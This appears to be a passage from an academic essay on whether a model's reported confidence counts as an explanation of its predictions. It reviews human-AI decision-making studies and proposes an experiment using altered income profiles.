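Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been better. People can also be wrong about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were, and a high confidence might sway a team that never mentions it. The study does show that a mixed team can do well, since final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the teams' first answers and 59.4% for a system chosen at random.

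Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people tried to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing part of a pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time at first and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. They then saw either a written explanation or a picture of which parts of the puzzle had influenced the system. Their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence in their answers rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

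A second experiment compared groups of people on similar puzzles. The system was right 60% of the time. People who also saw its probability for each option were right 60.5% of the time. This was the highest figure of any group, but it was not significantly better than the figures for people who saw only the system's answer or an explanation.

The third experiment, which used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools, had a very different result. The system was again right 60% of the time. Four groups of 20 people saw its answer, and three of the groups also saw additional information.

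| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The last column follows from the other two. With the AI-written explanation, for instance, accuracy is 0.6 × 89.2% plus 0.4 × 47.5%, or about 72.5%. The group shown this explanation was the only one to do better than the system. One plausible reason is that people can check a written argument about a logic question against the question itself, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check and a probability gives them nothing to check.

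The form of a written explanation can mislead people too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to trust. It may therefore be useful to express confidence in the explanation itself, as well as reporting it alongside.

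In experiments, people and AI systems working together seldom outperform both working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined results from 106 studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The income experiment fits this pattern, since participants did not improve on a model that was more accurate than they were.

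### From better reliance to explanation

Confidence sometimes improves reliance, at least when it is informative and people have something to contribute themselves. In those cases, Dorsch and Moll's principle would count it as a good explanation. To simplify their argument, however, they mostly apply only half of the principle, asking which explanations make a system seem more trustworthy. That half is not enough, because people who saw confidence in Ma and colleagues' experiment followed the model more often, including when it was wrong.

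The full principle has a different problem, which is that a display can support appropriate reliance without explaining the prediction. Suppose the income system had a red light, and someone who had seen everyone's tax return turned it on whenever the model's prediction was wrong. Because there are only two labels, users could get every case right by following the model when the light was off and choosing the other label when it was on. The light would support appropriate reliance as well as any display could, but users would learn nothing about why the model predicted "over $50,000" for the executive.

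Zhang and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this example. Half the participants did not know what the model had predicted when they decided whether to rely on it, but its confidence affected their decisions in the same way as everyone else's. It could hardly have done so by explaining why the model chose "over $50,000" rather than "under", because these participants did not know which it had chosen.

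Li and Steyvers provide an even clearer case. No color had more dots than another, and the researchers generated the confidence figures at random from one distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. Nothing about the dots could have explained the system's answers, yet participants learned to use its confidence to decide which answers to accept, without needing to know why it was high or low. In the reversed group, those who succeeded learned to treat low confidence as a sign that an answer was right.

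Confidence has the same effect on reliance even when it doesn't explain the prediction, so that effect can't show that confidence is an explanation. Defenders of Dorsch and Moll could still argue that confidence is only evidence in these experiments but may also be an explanation in other cases.

Explanations for decision-makers are meant to be used. A doctor with a patient waiting doesn't need a complete theory of the model, and even an accurate account is a poor explanation if she can't use it. People judge other explanations this way too. A plumber who is asked why the kitchen is flooding should mention the cracked pipe and leave out the chemistry of rust.

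This is a good way to choose among explanations, but the plumber's answer also has to be true and about the flood. A worried householder might find "My predictions are right nine times out of ten" more useful than an account of the pipe, but it would not explain the flood. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's usefulness from its faithfulness to the model. An explanation can make sense to people and help them achieve their goals without being faithful, and it may then mislead them about why the model made a decision.

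Nizri and colleagues' correction shows a problem with judging explanations only by their use. Reporting 90% confidence when the system's estimate is 80% may make people's decisions track its predictions more closely. If that were the intended use, the altered figure would count as a better explanation of the prediction than the accurate one.

Dorsch and Moll claim in a footnote that confidence explains why the model made its prediction. This is more interesting than the claim that confidence helps people rely on a system appropriately. Someone could define "explanation" in this field as anything that gives such help, but then the red light would be an explanation too.

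### An experiment on altered cases

To find out whether confidence helps users understand why a model made a prediction, researchers could test whether it helps them predict the model's label when some of the facts change. People who understand why a model predicted "over $50,000" should have some idea of which changes would make it predict "under".

Hase and Bansal (2020) ran this kind of test on several types of explanation. Dorsch and Moll report that feature-importance charts helped people predict a model's behavior on data like the income profiles better than if-then rules did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same type of chart had no detectable effect on reliance. Hase and Bansal's participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the contrast suggests that an explanation can help people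 understand a model without helping them rely on it.

A new experiment could test whether showing confidence affects how well people understand a model's predictions and how well they rely on the model. Suppose the model predicts "over $50,000" for a salesman with 60% confidence, which means the score for "over" is ahead by about 0.41. Changing his job to clerk would reduce the lead by 0.7 and reverse the prediction. Taking away a year of education would reduce it by 0.3 and leave the prediction unchanged. Participants would see the original prediction, with or without the confidence, and say which change would reverse it. They would also estimate his income themselves, so that researchers could measure how well they relied on the model.

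The 60% applies only to the original case, so it cannot help people choose between the two changes. Suppose people who saw it relied on the model more appropriately than people who had not, but were no better at choosing between the changes. Confidence would then have helped them decide when to believe the model, but would not have shown them what its label depended on. The researchers would need to include changes whose effects are hard to guess, since common sense alone might suggest that a job matters more than a year of school.

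A second task would test Dorsch and Moll's view more fairly. Participants would see only one change, from salesman to clerk, and say whether it would reverse the label. Each would see the confidence, the job's contribution to the score, both, or neither. Confidence alone should help a little, because a small lead is easier to overturn than a large one. Knowing only that the job contributed 0.7 more than a clerk's job would have is not enough either, because losing 0.7 would reverse a lead of 0.41 but not the executive's lead of 2.2.

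People who had both the confidence and the reason could work out the answer, although they would need practice in relating percentages to score leads. If they did much better than people who had only one of the two, confidence would have added information that the reason left out. That would be good evidence that confidence can be part of an explanation of the label, as long as the user also learns what the label depended on.
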